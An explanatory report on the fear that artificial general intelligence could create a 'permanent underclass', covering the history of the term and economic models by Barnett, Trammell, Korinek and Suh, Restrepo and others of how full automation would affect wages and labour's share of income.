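# Work, Universities and the "Permanent Underclass" After Artificial General Intelligence

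## What is the "permanent underclass" worry?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might create a "permanent underclass" of people whose labour has lost its market value, who own little capital, and who have no way to change either. The phrase spread through the AI companies and start-ups of the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025 and 2026, partly as a joke, but the economic problem behind it is serious. Most households live on wages. If machines could do all the work people do, and more cheaply, those households would need some other claim on what the machines produce, and it isn't obvious where they would get one.

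### From the factory floor to San Francisco

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate in 1962. According to Aponte's *Definitions of the Underclass*, Myrdal meant the long-term poor, who had gained little or nothing from the postwar boom, and he blamed their poverty far more on structural unemployment than on their own conduct. Employers wanted more skill and schooling than before, and people at the bottom were the least able to get either. A reviewer of Myrdal's book in The New York Review of Books wrote that untrained workers who lost their jobs remained "not only unemployed but unemployable", and that their low spending held back the growth of the industries that had let them go.

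In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum signed by Myrdal, the chemist Linus Pauling and some two dozen others. It was mainly about "cybernation", the committee's word for computers joined to self-regulating machines. The signatories wrote that a "permanent impoverished and jobless class" already existed amid potential abundance. By their estimate, more than 8 million Americans wanted work but had none, twice the official count, and a durable machine could cost as little as a third of a year's wages for the worker it replaced. They most emphasized what they called the income-through-jobs link. Because people earned the right to consume by holding a job, machines that needed few workers could produce plenty of goods and still leave many people unable to buy them.

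The forecast was wrong, at least for its own time. American unemployment fell below 4 percent before the end of the 1960s, and people could move into the many jobs that machines couldn't do. That is a reason to be cautious about repeating the prediction now, but a limited one, because the present worry is about machines that could also do the jobs people would move into.

Even the idea that educated workers would be next is old. In their foreword to *The Economics of Equality*, a 1964 League for Industrial Democracy pamphlet by the civil rights organiser Tom Kahn, A. Philip Randolph and Michael Harrington saw computers moving from blue-collar jobs into clerical work and middle-level decisions at American Airlines and Westinghouse.

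Aponte dates the change in the word's meaning to 1977, when a *Time* cover story used "underclass" for the minority poor of the big cities and focused on crime, welfare and deviant values. Journalists and then scholars began to define the underclass by its behaviour, which in Aponte's view kept alive the belief that many poor people were solely to blame for their poverty. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant calls the result a racialised folk devil. In the Silicon Valley usage, which is close to Myrdal's earlier one, people fall into the underclass because of what machines can do, regardless of their behaviour.

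The journalist Jasmine Sun brought this newer sense to a wide public with a *New York Times* essay in spring 2026. According to her *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she drew on more than 50 interviews with researchers, economists and policy people. She reported that most people she knew in the AI industry thought "the median person is screwed". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes her account of the fear, which is that people have a limited time to build wealth before machines can fully replace human labour. After that, everyone would stay "frozen in our current class positions", the rich with superintelligent machines to deploy and the rest on welfare.

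It is hard to say how many people really believe this. Sun told Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that the phrase was in many ways a meme and a hyperbole, and that she would not call it the sincere belief of most people in Silicon Valley. She did find a milder expectation nearly everywhere, that AI would by default raise inequality and make it harder to move up. Even as a joke, the phrase affects what people do. Engineers in their twenties told her they had to take a particular job to "escape the permanent underclass". According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast conversation with Sun, almost every AI researcher she asked had no advice for an ordinary 17-year-old, and some were building advanced AI partly to secure their own future.

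Sun thinks the industry's fear is honest but may be mistaken. She considers it honest because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI softened their talk of job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public, the opposite of what one would expect from marketing. She thinks it may be mistaken because AI researchers generalise from programming, often the only job they have had. Programming has huge stores of public examples, the context needed for the work is already on the computer, and anyone can check whether the code runs. Most jobs have none of these features. The essay is therefore good evidence of one industry's mood but weak evidence about the future of work, and Sun doesn't claim more for it than that.

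### Machines, wages and shares of income

The worry rests on a few economic ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do, given enough computing power. Some writers use a looser definition. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), for example, calls an economy "post-AGI" if AI can handle a large share of valuable cognitive work. In a fully automated economy, machines produce goods, and the machines that make them, without human labour. AGI would make full automation possible but not immediate, since someone would still have to build the robots and data centres.

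Someone would also have to pay for compute, the computing power used to run AI systems. Compute takes chips, electricity and land, and Ruan thinks all three could stay scarce even after AGI. Even if a machine can do a job, an employer will use it only if running it costs less than the worker's wage. One Chinese reader of Sun's essay, whom Sun quotes, pointed out that replacing someone who earns 3,000 yuan a month with AI would lose money, while American jobs paying $100,000 a year were the obvious targets.

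The cost of a machine can limit what people are paid for the same work. To explain why, economists start from the marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. Suppose ten translators in an office produce 100 pages a day and an eleventh brings the total to 108. The eleventh translator's marginal product is eight pages a day, and the employer will pay up to what those eight pages sell for. Where employers compete for workers, the wage tends toward that amount. But if a machine can produce eight equally good pages for a dollar, no employer will pay a person much more than a dollar for them, however long the person trained.

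The same reasoning applies to capital, whose marginal product sets its return in a competitive market. National income therefore splits into a labour share, which people receive as wages, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and other assets. Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. If national income triples from 100 to 300 while the labour share drops from 60 to 30 percent, total wages rise from 60 to 90. Workers are better off but much further behind the owners. Much confusion about AI and jobs comes from treating a falling labour share and falling wages as the same thing.

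Which outcome to expect depends on whether machines are complements to labour or substitutes for it. Trammell and Patel illustrate the difference with hammers and hands in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Hammers and hands are complements because each makes the other more productive. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to swing them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful. This is the ordinary case in economics. Acemoglu (2024) notes in *Capital and Wages* that in standard production functions, more capital raises wages as long as labour markets are competitive. But a hammer that swings itself is a substitute for the hand, and the owner of a thousand of them has no reason to hire anyone.

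The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital replaces labour. Adding capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above one, when capital and labour are called gross substitutes, and lowers it if the elasticity is below one, when they are called gross complements.

The same AI tool can assist one worker and replace another. Sun gives the example of an image generator at a design firm. A senior designer developing a new brand with the company's executives uses it to mock up ideas faster. The junior designer who drew illustrations for the company blog loses their job, because the blog's editors can now prompt the generator themselves. Similarly, a coding tool may lead a start-up with a long list of unbuilt features to keep hiring, and give a shrinking software firm a reason to cut half its engineers. Because customers decide how to use the tools, Sun has little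 faith in promises to build only AI that assists people.

### Three separate claims

People who talk about a permanent underclass are usually making three claims at once, and any of them could be true without the others.

- The wage claim: human labour loses its market value, so that most people cannot earn a living by working.
- The capital claim: people who start without capital cannot acquire it.
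- The political claim: the same people also lose the political means to change their position.

The wage claim gets nearly all the attention, but the loss of wages would not create an underclass on its own. If everyone owned a decent share of the machines, a world without wages would look more like early retirement. If few people owned the machines but voters could still tax them, people without capital could live on what the state paid out. An underclass would therefore be permanent only if the capital claim and the political claim both held.

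The capital claim rests on the fact that people who inherit nothing normally build wealth by saving out of their pay, and without pay they can't save. This reasoning is behind the rush for jobs at AI companies while such jobs exist. Trammell and Patel go further and argue that inequality would probably keep growing without strong redistribution. In China, 格隆 (2026) questions whether the people now at the top would stay there. In *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A Terrifying Idea Is Going Around Silicon Valley"), 格隆 asks why elites assume that AI will hurt only ordinary people, and cites Chegg, an American homework-help company that has lost more than 99.5 percent of its peak market value. The example shows that particular fortunes can vanish, but it offers little reassurance to people who have none. An investor who held shares in many companies could lose everything in Chegg and still be rich, and the same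 commentary puts the big cloud companies' spending on computing power at over $320 billion.

As for the political claim, workers have leverage partly because employers and governments need them. They can strike or quit, and the taxes on their pay fund the state. People whom nobody needed would have little leverage beyond their votes, if those still counted. Sun herself calls the making of an underclass "a policy choice", which in effect denies the political claim, because people are not locked in if society can choose otherwise.

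The wage claim could also be false while the other two are true. One of the most common replies to Sun's essay on Instagram was that America already has an underclass. Those readers were describing people who have jobs but whose wages are too low to save from and whose votes seem to change little, a situation that can exist without AGI.

### Why academics are a telling case

Academics depend on the price of expert thinking in more ways than almost anyone else. A chemistry professor sells it as research and advice and teaches it to students who plan to sell it themselves, and her university grants degrees certifying that they can. If that price fell toward the cost of running a machine, her research, her teaching and the degree would all lose market value at once. An engineer would lose a job, but engineering firms don't also depend on fees from people who hope to become engineers.

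Another reason is that education was the way out of the first underclass. Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz had said that new machines had, on average, the skills of a high-school graduate, and the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution concluded that people needed at least a high-school diploma to compete with them. Myrdal wanted a massive retraining programme. Such advice works as long as more education gives people skills that machines lack, but AGI, by definition, can do both the graduate's job and the professor's. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman, 2026) presents AI as a threat to meritocracy itself, and Sun told Truex, a professor, that people are so anxious now because the worry has reached highly educated people who never expected to belong to any underclass.

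However, degrees can also lose value for reasons other than AI. China began greatly expanding college enrolment in 1999 and now has more young knowledge workers than suitable jobs. When Sun told her 24-year-old cousin there that American graduates blamed AI for their trouble finding work, he scoffed and said that in China "there are too many people". Graduate unemployment alone is therefore poor evidence that machines have begun to replace expert thinking.

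### "If" and "when"

Most economists do not expect the extreme scenario, as Sun says in her essay. The best numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed academic economists, AI-company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expects AI to advance substantially by 2030. That respondent also expects annual growth of 2.5 percent, somewhat above the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0 percent, and a small decline in the share of people in the labour force, about what an ageing population would produce anyway. Economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress at 14 percent.

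These answers are less direct evidence about a permanent underclass than they seem. They mostly concern the years to 2030, and they date from before March 2026, so they don't reflect what AI systems did later that year. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks but falls short of AGI, and even then the experts forecast substantial economic effects. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), forecasts of AI's economic impact differ so much mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and economists, with a few exceptions, do not.

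Much of the quarrel is over whether and when AGI will arrive. What it would do to wages, ownership and political power is a separate question, and an economist who thinks AGI is fifty years off may still agree with the most pessimistic engineers about its effects. Ruan therefore treats "post-AGI" as a class of scenarios with no date attached. A healthy job market today is some evidence that AGI is not here yet, but only weak evidence about what AGI would do to pay, because nobody in that market has had to compete with a machine that can do every job.

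## Would wages fall if machines could do every job?

AGI could lower wages, but it wouldn't necessarily. The result depends on how fast capital and technology grow alongside the machine workers, and on whether anything essential, such as land, runs short. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) uses one equation to argue that wages could fall, and most replies can be stated as changes to that equation.

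### A flood of new workers

The equation is a standard production function:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ

Y is the economy's output, L the amount of labour, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings, roads) and A the level of technology. The exponents a and b are both positive, add up to no more than one, and measure how strongly output responds to each input. The wage is labour's marginal product, which here is

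wage = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ

Because a is below one, the exponent on L is negative, so adding labour lowers the wage unless A or K also rises. Barnett then counts AI as labour, so if an AI system can do anything a worker can, running a million copies of it has the same effect on the wage as adding a million workers.

Suppose a is 0.6, and human and AI workers together number a thousand times today's workforce, while factories, railways and power lines stay as they are. Wages would then fall to 1,000 to the power −0.4, or about 6 percent, of their old level, so someone who earned $50,000 a year would earn a little over $3,000. Barnett thinks a milder fall is plausible for a while, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and permitting.

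He also calls this version imprecise, since AI workers could build factories too. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage is multiplied by 1,000 to the power a + b − 1. When a and b add up to exactly one, the wage stays the same. Economists call this case constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both workers and machines doubles output. But if a + b is 0.9, the wage falls to about half, and A must double to restore it. Each further thousandfold increase in both workers and capital would require A to double again.

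The exponents could add up to less than one because of a fixed factor, an input whose supply cannot grow with the rest of the economy. Barnett uses land as the fixed factor, which would have an exponent of 0.1 in this example. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on scarce farmland kept most people near subsistence. Since then technology has improved faster than population has grown, and he thinks it could stay ahead for many years after AGI.

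He doesn't expect it to stay ahead forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once A stops growing, each new batch of AI workers lowers the wage toward the cost of sustaining a worker. That cost used to be a floor for human wages because starvation shrank the workforce until wages recovered. An AI worker that needs less energy than a human body would remove that floor, and its owners could outbid farmers for land.

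Barnett puts the chance of wages below subsistence at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses, and the argument from physical limits gives them little support, because a limit that technology reaches sometime in 30,000 years may not matter in the next hundred. The 2045 figure has to rest mostly on the first version, in which AI workers multiply faster than the capital they need. Both figures are only about wages, and Barnett expects that people could still live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity.

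### Would machines make workers more productive?

One person who replied to Barnett online asked why AI should count as labour, since companies invest in chips and software just as they once invested in power looms and trains, and two centuries of such investment raised wages. Moving AI from labour (L) to capital (K) in the equation does turn the fall in wages into a rise. But looms and trains needed people to run them. The commenter also listed reasons why AI won't replace everyone at once, such as licensing rules and customers who want to deal with a person. So the commenter mostly doubted that full automation will come, and said less about what would happen to pay if it did.

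A better reply is that AI would also raise A by doing research. If a + b were 0.9 and workers and capital both grew by 30 percent a year, technology would have to improve by about 2.7 percent a year to keep the wage steady. That is fast by historical standards, but modest for an economy with vast numbers of machine researchers.

Economists have also argued formally that capital will catch up. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, show that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. Average wages rise if investment goods such as machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data. Intuitively, cheaper machines give each worker more machines to work with. However, Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings help to finance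 automation, so automation that cuts pay too quickly can run short of funds. This limit disappears once capital and AI earn enough for their owners to finance further automation from that income alone.

The effect of cheap machines on wages also depends on what else capital could be used for. A machine might match a translator's page for a dollar, but that price reflects what electricity and computing cost now, when they can produce only some things. If they could produce almost anything, their owners could charge much more for them, and the translator might still be able to compete. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell argues that people often miss this because they reason from one industry to the whole economy.

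In one of Trammell's examples, robots can do everything people do, and both need equipment. Firms divide their capital between robots and equipment so that the last dollar earns the same in either use. If capital's exponent is one third, each worker, human or robot, ends up with equipment worth half the price of a robot. Suppose a person now works with $200,000 of equipment (the amounts are invented, but the ratios follow from Trammell's formula). If a robot costs $800,000, firms first buy more equipment, and robots become worth building only once each person has $400,000 of it and earns about 26 percent more. If a robot costs $100,000, each worker ends up with only $50,000 of equipment, and the wage falls by about 37 percent. Sufficiently cheap robots therefore lower pay even with constant returns and no shortage of land.

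The table gives Trammell's results for an economy in which all capital is alike and grows plentiful, while labour-augmenting technology stays put.

| If all inputs double, output | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | unclear | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | unclear |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

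In reality, some capital helps people work and some works without them. Trammell shows that wages can then fall even in the middle row's hopeful case. If a data centre that runs itself earns a high return, investors stop buying tools for people until those tools earn as much. With capital's exponent again at one third, a fourfold rise in what machines produce on their own halves the wage. To keep wages from falling, the technology that helps people would have to improve at least half as fast as the technology that works without them. The argument that cheaper machines leave workers better equipped therefore holds only while investors can't earn much more by buying something else.

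Barnett commented under the post that its conditions for a fall in wages were almost exactly his own. Another reader was puzzled, because Barnett had made starvation wages sound fairly likely, while the post had made any fall seem to require a strange combination of assumptions. Barnett answered that he found the assumptions plausible. Trammell took no position on the odds but said he might be more pessimistic than Barnett, because capital could move away from uses that help workers.

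### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists would say that people will always have something to sell, even if machines are better at everything. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it is true. Suppose a server can draft 60 contracts or edit 20 papers in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or edit one paper. The server is better at both, but its owner gives up three contracts for every paper it edits, while the person gives up only one. Editing is therefore the person's comparative advantage. If she edits a paper and trades it for two contracts, she gets twice as many contracts as she could have drafted in that time, and the server's owner gives up two contracts for the paper instead of three.

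Both sides are guaranteed to do better by trading than by producing everything themselves, but that doesn't determine how much food two contracts will buy. As with the translator, the machine's cost caps the editor's pay, so she earns at most the price of three minutes on the server for an hour's work. She can live decently if computing is so scarce that three minutes cost $40, but if they cost four cents, she has a job she can't live on. As Barnett says, a job can always be "created" for someone who will accept an arbitrarily low wage.

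Even the guarantee assumes that people could produce for themselves if they didn't trade. A commenter on the reply to Barnett pointed out that people need land for food and shelter. If the same land can hold machines that do a person's job many times over, the person can't afford the rent. The argument then becomes one about the prices of compute and land. The economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that compute is scarce and finds that total wages would rise.

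### Is there always a harder task?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path from machines that can do no work to machines that can do all of it. The paper breaks work into tiny tasks, such as recalling an economic theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by the compute a machine would need. Machines can do every task up to a certain level of compute, which rises exponentially, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of any one limits what the others can produce.

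At first automation raises wages. Machines take the easy tasks, people concentrate on the others, and output rises enough to outweigh the loss of tasks to machines. But as automation continues, the tasks that only people can do become too few to occupy everyone, and some people have to work on tasks that machines can also do. From then on all workers earn what a unit of capital earns, including those still doing the hard tasks, because other workers could replace them.

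The turning point depends on how much capital there is relative to labour. With equal amounts, it comes when machines can do half of all tasks, and with ten times as much capital as labour, it comes when they can do ten elevenths. In the second case, if tasks are strong complements, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Wages start to drop when machines can do around 83 percent, and they fall by about 85 percent. If the model is even roughly right, years of rising pay wouldn't mean that the drop was far away.

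Saving delays the turning point, because more capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, wages can keep rising for ever. With the parameter values in their simulations, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 percent a year, capital accumulates too slowly to keep labour scarce, and wages collapse.

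Their four scenarios show what the assumption about complexity does:

- In "business as usual", complexity has no upper limit and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages roughly keep pace.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, complexity has an upper limit and automation reaches it in 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do the last task. Output goes on to grow by 18 percent a year.
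- In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the "bout of automation", machines quickly take most tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when enough capital has built up.

Korinek and Suh justify the upper limit by the finite computing capacity of the human brain. That seems reasonable, and it hardly matters here, because AGI as this report defines it can do every task that people do for pay. In the hopeful scenario, AGI never fully arrives. Even then, the remaining tasks may not stay safe from automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which production generates data that AI can learn from. When tasks are complements, the economy produces more of the ones people do, AI gets better at them, and long-run wages stagnate.

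That wages would collapse is more certain than how far they would fall. With the starting values used in the simulations, the wage falls by about 64 percent. Trammell considers the simulations' calculation of where wages would settle misguided. A modeller who makes capital more substitutable for labour has to decide what else to hold constant, and an equally defensible choice gives a very different wage.

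When everything else can multiply, a factor in fixed supply can lower wages even if it receives only a small share of output. Trammell notes that natural resources now receive a small share, which makes constant returns a fair approximation for an economy not too different from today's. But when Korinek and Suh gave a fixed factor such as minerals a 10 percent share in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years and labour lost its scarcity after 25. Without the fixed factor, wages in that scenario rose for ever.

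However, that simulation held technology constant. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, technology and output eventually grew without limit, and wages rose too. They think scarcity and technological growth would both affect wages, but they have no model that combines them. Barnett is in effect betting that scarcity will eventually outweigh technological growth.

The average wage can also hide large differences between workers. In another version of the model, people differ in the hardest task they can do. As machines take on harder tasks, the shrinking group of people who can do what machines can't earns more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead. The people with the most human capital, meaning skills and knowledge that raise their earnings, lose the most when machines become able to do their hardest tasks.

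A government could avoid the collapse in wages by holding automation back. In the 20-year scenario, a government that did this from year 14 could keep wages growing exponentially. The country would lose little output at first, but it would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

### Higher pay, smaller share

Economists disagree much less about labour's share of income than about wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would reduce labour's share under a wide range of assumptions. Wages could still rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

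The effect on total wages depends heavily on economic growth. If the labour share halved over 20 years, output would have to grow by about 3.5 percent a year to keep total wages from falling. Total wages would fall by about a quarter at 2 percent growth and more than triple at 10 percent. According to Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), growth of 5, 10 or 15 percent a year would make it surprisingly easy to compensate workers even after very large displacement, though particular occupations could still lose badly. Compensation would be harder if growth stayed ordinary while the labour share fell sharply.

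Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out when pay and the labour share part company. In this model, firms combine physical capital with a mixture of human labour and AI, and everything turns on the elasticity of substitution between those two. There are two thresholds:

- More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1.
- More AI lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of output. With α at 0.33, that is about 3.03.

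Between the thresholds, workers get a smaller share of income but higher wages. Yango assumes an elasticity of 2. With physical capital and hours worked held constant, 10 percent more AI then raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, while the labour share falls by 1.03 percent. The wage rises because, at this elasticity, the gain from AI making each worker more productive slightly outweighs the loss from AI taking over some of the work.

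Yango calls an elasticity above 3 empirically implausible. Most of the estimates cited lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3. But these measure how easily capital in general has replaced labour, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. AGI could do everything a worker does, so the elasticity would presumably be very high. At the extreme, the model adds human and AI workers together, and its production function becomes the same as Barnett's. More AI then lowers the wage as long as physical capital is fixed.

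Average pay can also give a false picture of how workers are doing, because it covers only people who have jobs. In the model by Edhan and Hellman, people keep doing a job as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a human. Near full automation, the total paid to workers can shrink because few such jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

### What past data can show

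The most optimistic empirical result comes from *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per unit of labour. A wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. Technology that relies more on machines lowers the labour share but can raise output per hour, especially where capital is plentiful. Automation that lowers the labour share therefore raises pay if the share is above its wage-maximising level, and cuts pay if the share is already below it.

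Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is too high, in this sense, in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. For the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share (from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, say) would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

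There is reason for some caution about these numbers. The American estimate uses 66 years of data, but the other countries have at most 27 years each and share one set of fitted parameters. The method also relies on an approximation that is valid when the elasticity of substitution is near one. The fitted value is 0.92 for the United States but 0.72, with a wide margin of error, for the other countries. Autor and Kausik also warn that if employers' market power caused the labour share to fall, wages would fall too.

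A deeper problem is that the result depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of their production function, where the elasticity is exactly one, the wage-maximising labour share is one divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour worked. With $250 of capital per hour, that share is 18 percent if capital is measured in single dollars and 31 percent if it is measured in tens of dollars. If it is measured in hundreds, wages rise with the labour share all the way to 100 percent. The theorem is sound, but applying it requires deciding what stays constant as technology changes. Trammell makes the same complaint about Korinek and Suh.

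Even if the estimates are right for today's economy, they don't apply to full automation. The theorem implies that, for any given amount of capital per worker, wages fall to zero if the labour share does. Full automation pushes the share toward zero, so wages would avoid falling only if output per worker grew fast enough to offset the decline. Data from 1954 to 2019 can't show whether it would, because people still had to run the machines in those years.

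The low elasticities in past data are less reassuring than they seem. In the model by Korinek and Suh, the point at which labour stops being scarce depends on how many tasks machines can do and how much capital there is, not on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. People and machines look like complements until that point, but afterwards one more worker is worth exactly as much as one more unit of capital, even if tasks are still as hard to substitute for one another as before.

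## Would the economy still need human work?

An economy with AGI would still have uses for human work, but it could grow without it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this from a model in which machines can do everything people do and compute keeps getting more plentiful. Wages in the model stay positive and are higher on average than they would be without AI, but labour's share of income shrinks toward zero.

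Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses on the title page that he has belonged to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025) describes the council as ten economic thinkers, including Anton Korinek, who advise the company on AI's effects on jobs, growth and society. An AI company would no doubt welcome Restrepo's conclusion that workers as a group come out ahead, but he proves each result from stated assumptions that readers can judge, as several economists have.

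### What the model assumes

The model rests on two premises:

- Machines can do every kind of work that people do, using a finite amount of compute for each.
- The total amount of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

In this model, AGI is the knowledge of how to use compute to do human work. That knowledge makes it possible to automate a job, but firms may have better uses for the compute. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that drives the machines as part of compute.

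Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, even in jobs where customers want a human being. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, has perfect knowledge of the patient, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that patients would insist on a person instead. In his model, a preference for people raises the amount of compute needed to automate a job but never makes automation impossible.

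Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, the formal comment on the chapter, don't think this works for athletes, because sport gets its value from human struggle and achievement. But they also show that the economy can grow without limit even if people keep sport to themselves, as long as machines can do a set of tasks that is sufficient for growth.

The premise that computing power will keep growing extends a long trend. By the estimates Restrepo cites, the economy's computers could together perform 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007. They can now perform about 10²¹, and might one day reach a very distant limit of 10⁵⁴.

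### Which work does growth depend on?

In any economy that grows without limit, bottleneck work has to expand or become infinitely valuable. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed, and the value of a little more of it can level off, while output grows for ever. Restrepo suggests that energy, food, shelter, logistics, science and defence are bottlenecks. Arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges may be supplementary, since people would value more of them but wouldn't treat a shortage as a crisis.

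The word "bottleneck" caused some confusion when Restrepo presented the paper at a conference. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin report that people there took the word to mean a small step in today's production that AI can't do, such as supplying a bank account number. Restrepo means almost the opposite, the work that machines will take over because growth depends on it.

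Benzell suggests translating the distinction into elasticities, so that bottleneck work is roughly a gross complement to everything else and supplementary work is a gross substitute. The actual definition of supplementary work is stricter. Suppose the number of live concerts is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between concerts and everything else is two. If total output rises a hundredfold, the price of one more concert rises about tenfold, and it keeps rising as long as output does. Concerts would then be a bottleneck even though they are gross substitutes. They would be supplementary only if the price people will pay for another concert eventually stopped rising as they got richer.

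In the slides for his talk, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo considers whether art or sport could be a bottleneck that machines never relieve. He doubts it, because human performers have to compete with entertainment made by AI. Even if everyone found some form of art infinitely valuable, he argues, only a few people's pay would keep rising as a result.

To see why machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, suppose only people repaired power lines. Everything else would grow with compute, but the number of repairs would depend on the number of people. If repair is a bottleneck, the value of one more repair would rise without limit. A repair takes a fixed amount of compute, and what that compute could earn elsewhere doesn't rise in the long run. So eventually, moving some compute to power lines would raise output, and a competitive economy would move it. People could keep repairing lines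 alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on them.

The value of one more unit of supplementary work levels off, possibly below what the compute could earn elsewhere. In that case, machines could do the work, but it wouldn't be worth the compute. Restrepo thinks much of today's work may be like this, and that firms might never automate it.

The result seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that machines and people should each specialise. In the slides, Restrepo imagines machines baking bread while people make wine. As compute grows, the economy gets more bread but no more wine, until another loaf is worth very little compared with another bottle. Machines should then make wine too. David Ricardo's original example of trade requires only one of the two countries to specialise. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price,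 and the AGI economy would be like the larger country.

### What a worker is worth

Once machines work on every task, it is possible to measure people's work in compute. Suppose a machine needs 5 units of compute to do an hour of bookkeeping and 20 units to do an hour of plumbing. A person who spends an hour plumbing frees 20 units for something else, so the economy is exactly as well off as if that person had stayed at home and it had 20 more units of compute. The same conversion works for every worker, which means that all human work can go into one pool with the machines' compute. With constant returns to scale, output is proportional to the size of the pool, so

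Y = A(Q + H)

Here Y is output, Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. If people reserve some supplementary work for themselves, it adds another term, which is always smaller than what the compute needed to replace that work could produce.

Before AGI, people and machines made each other more productive. In this equation, their outputs are simply added together, so more compute raises total output but doesn't change what one more worker contributes.

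Someone who can do both jobs will choose plumbing, because it saves more compute, and will earn 20A an hour, the cost of the compute that could do the same work. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because a higher wage would make automation worthwhile. Restrepo therefore expects these jobs to be stable but not to offer rising pay.

In the earlier example of the server and the editor, an hour of editing could be worth as little as four cents. Constant returns rule out such an endless decline here, because however much compute there is, one more unit can always be put to use and yields at least A.

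The table shows what happens as compute grows, with A set to 1 and human work worth 100 units of compute throughout.

| Compute | Human work | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but all the growth has gone to the owners of compute. From the second row to the third, compute rises tenfold and output 9.2-fold, so the economy eventually grows about as fast as compute. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Benzell points out that this growth would depend on how much of its income a country saves and reinvests, which would make the national saving rate far more important than it is now.

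### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo uses a thought experiment about a zone without AGI to show that flat wages would not be miserably low.

Suppose workers earned $50,000 a year on average before machines could do any of their work. After AGI, a government moves 1 percent of them, a representative mix, into a zone where they produce things the old way. With constant returns, a small economy is as productive per person as a large one, so they again produce an average of $50,000 worth of goods each. The rest of the economy loses their contribution, which equals their wage. If the average wage after AGI were $40,000, the move would raise total output by $10,000 per worker moved. But in a competitive economy no such move can raise output, because firms would already have made it. The average wage must therefore be at least $50,000, whether or not the zone is ever built.

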